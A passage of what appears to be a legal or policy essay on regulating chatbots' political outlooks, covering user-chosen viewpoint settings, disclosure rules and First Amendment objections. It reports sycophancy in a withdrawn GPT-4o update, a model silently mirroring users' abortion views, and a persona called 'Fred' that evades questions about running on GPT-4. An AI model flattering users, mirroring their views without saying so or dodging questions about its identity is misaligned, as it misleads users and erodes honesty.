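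Developers that compete for users also have a reason to offer each user a comfortable outlook, with or without a legal duty. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering, and said it had relied too heavily on users' short-term feedback.

An outlook the user chooses is still better than one a model adopts without telling them, as GPT did when it mirrored users' views on abortion in Timoneda's test. A user who selects "the landlords' case" at least knows that another case exists. A law could make this more likely by requiring a balanced default, keeping the chosen outlook visible beside each answer, and banning the use of chat history to guess the setting. Labels alone may not be enough, because recognising a chatbot's bias didn't protect people from its influence in the budget experiment by Fisher, Feng and colleagues.

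A mandatory setting would also face a harder legal test than disclosure. A developer that opposed the rent cap could object to building a mode that argues for it, much as the designer in *303 Creative* objected to making certain websites. A voluntary setting wouldn't raise this objection.

A setting in ChatGPT also wouldn't help people who use the model through another company's app. OpenAI's 2025 rules let a business customer instruct the model to oppose affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. In another example from OpenAI, a company names the model Fred and tells it not to reveal that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, the approved answer is that Fred isn't sure. It would be more useful to these users to require the business to tell them that it had chosen the chatbot's political outlook.
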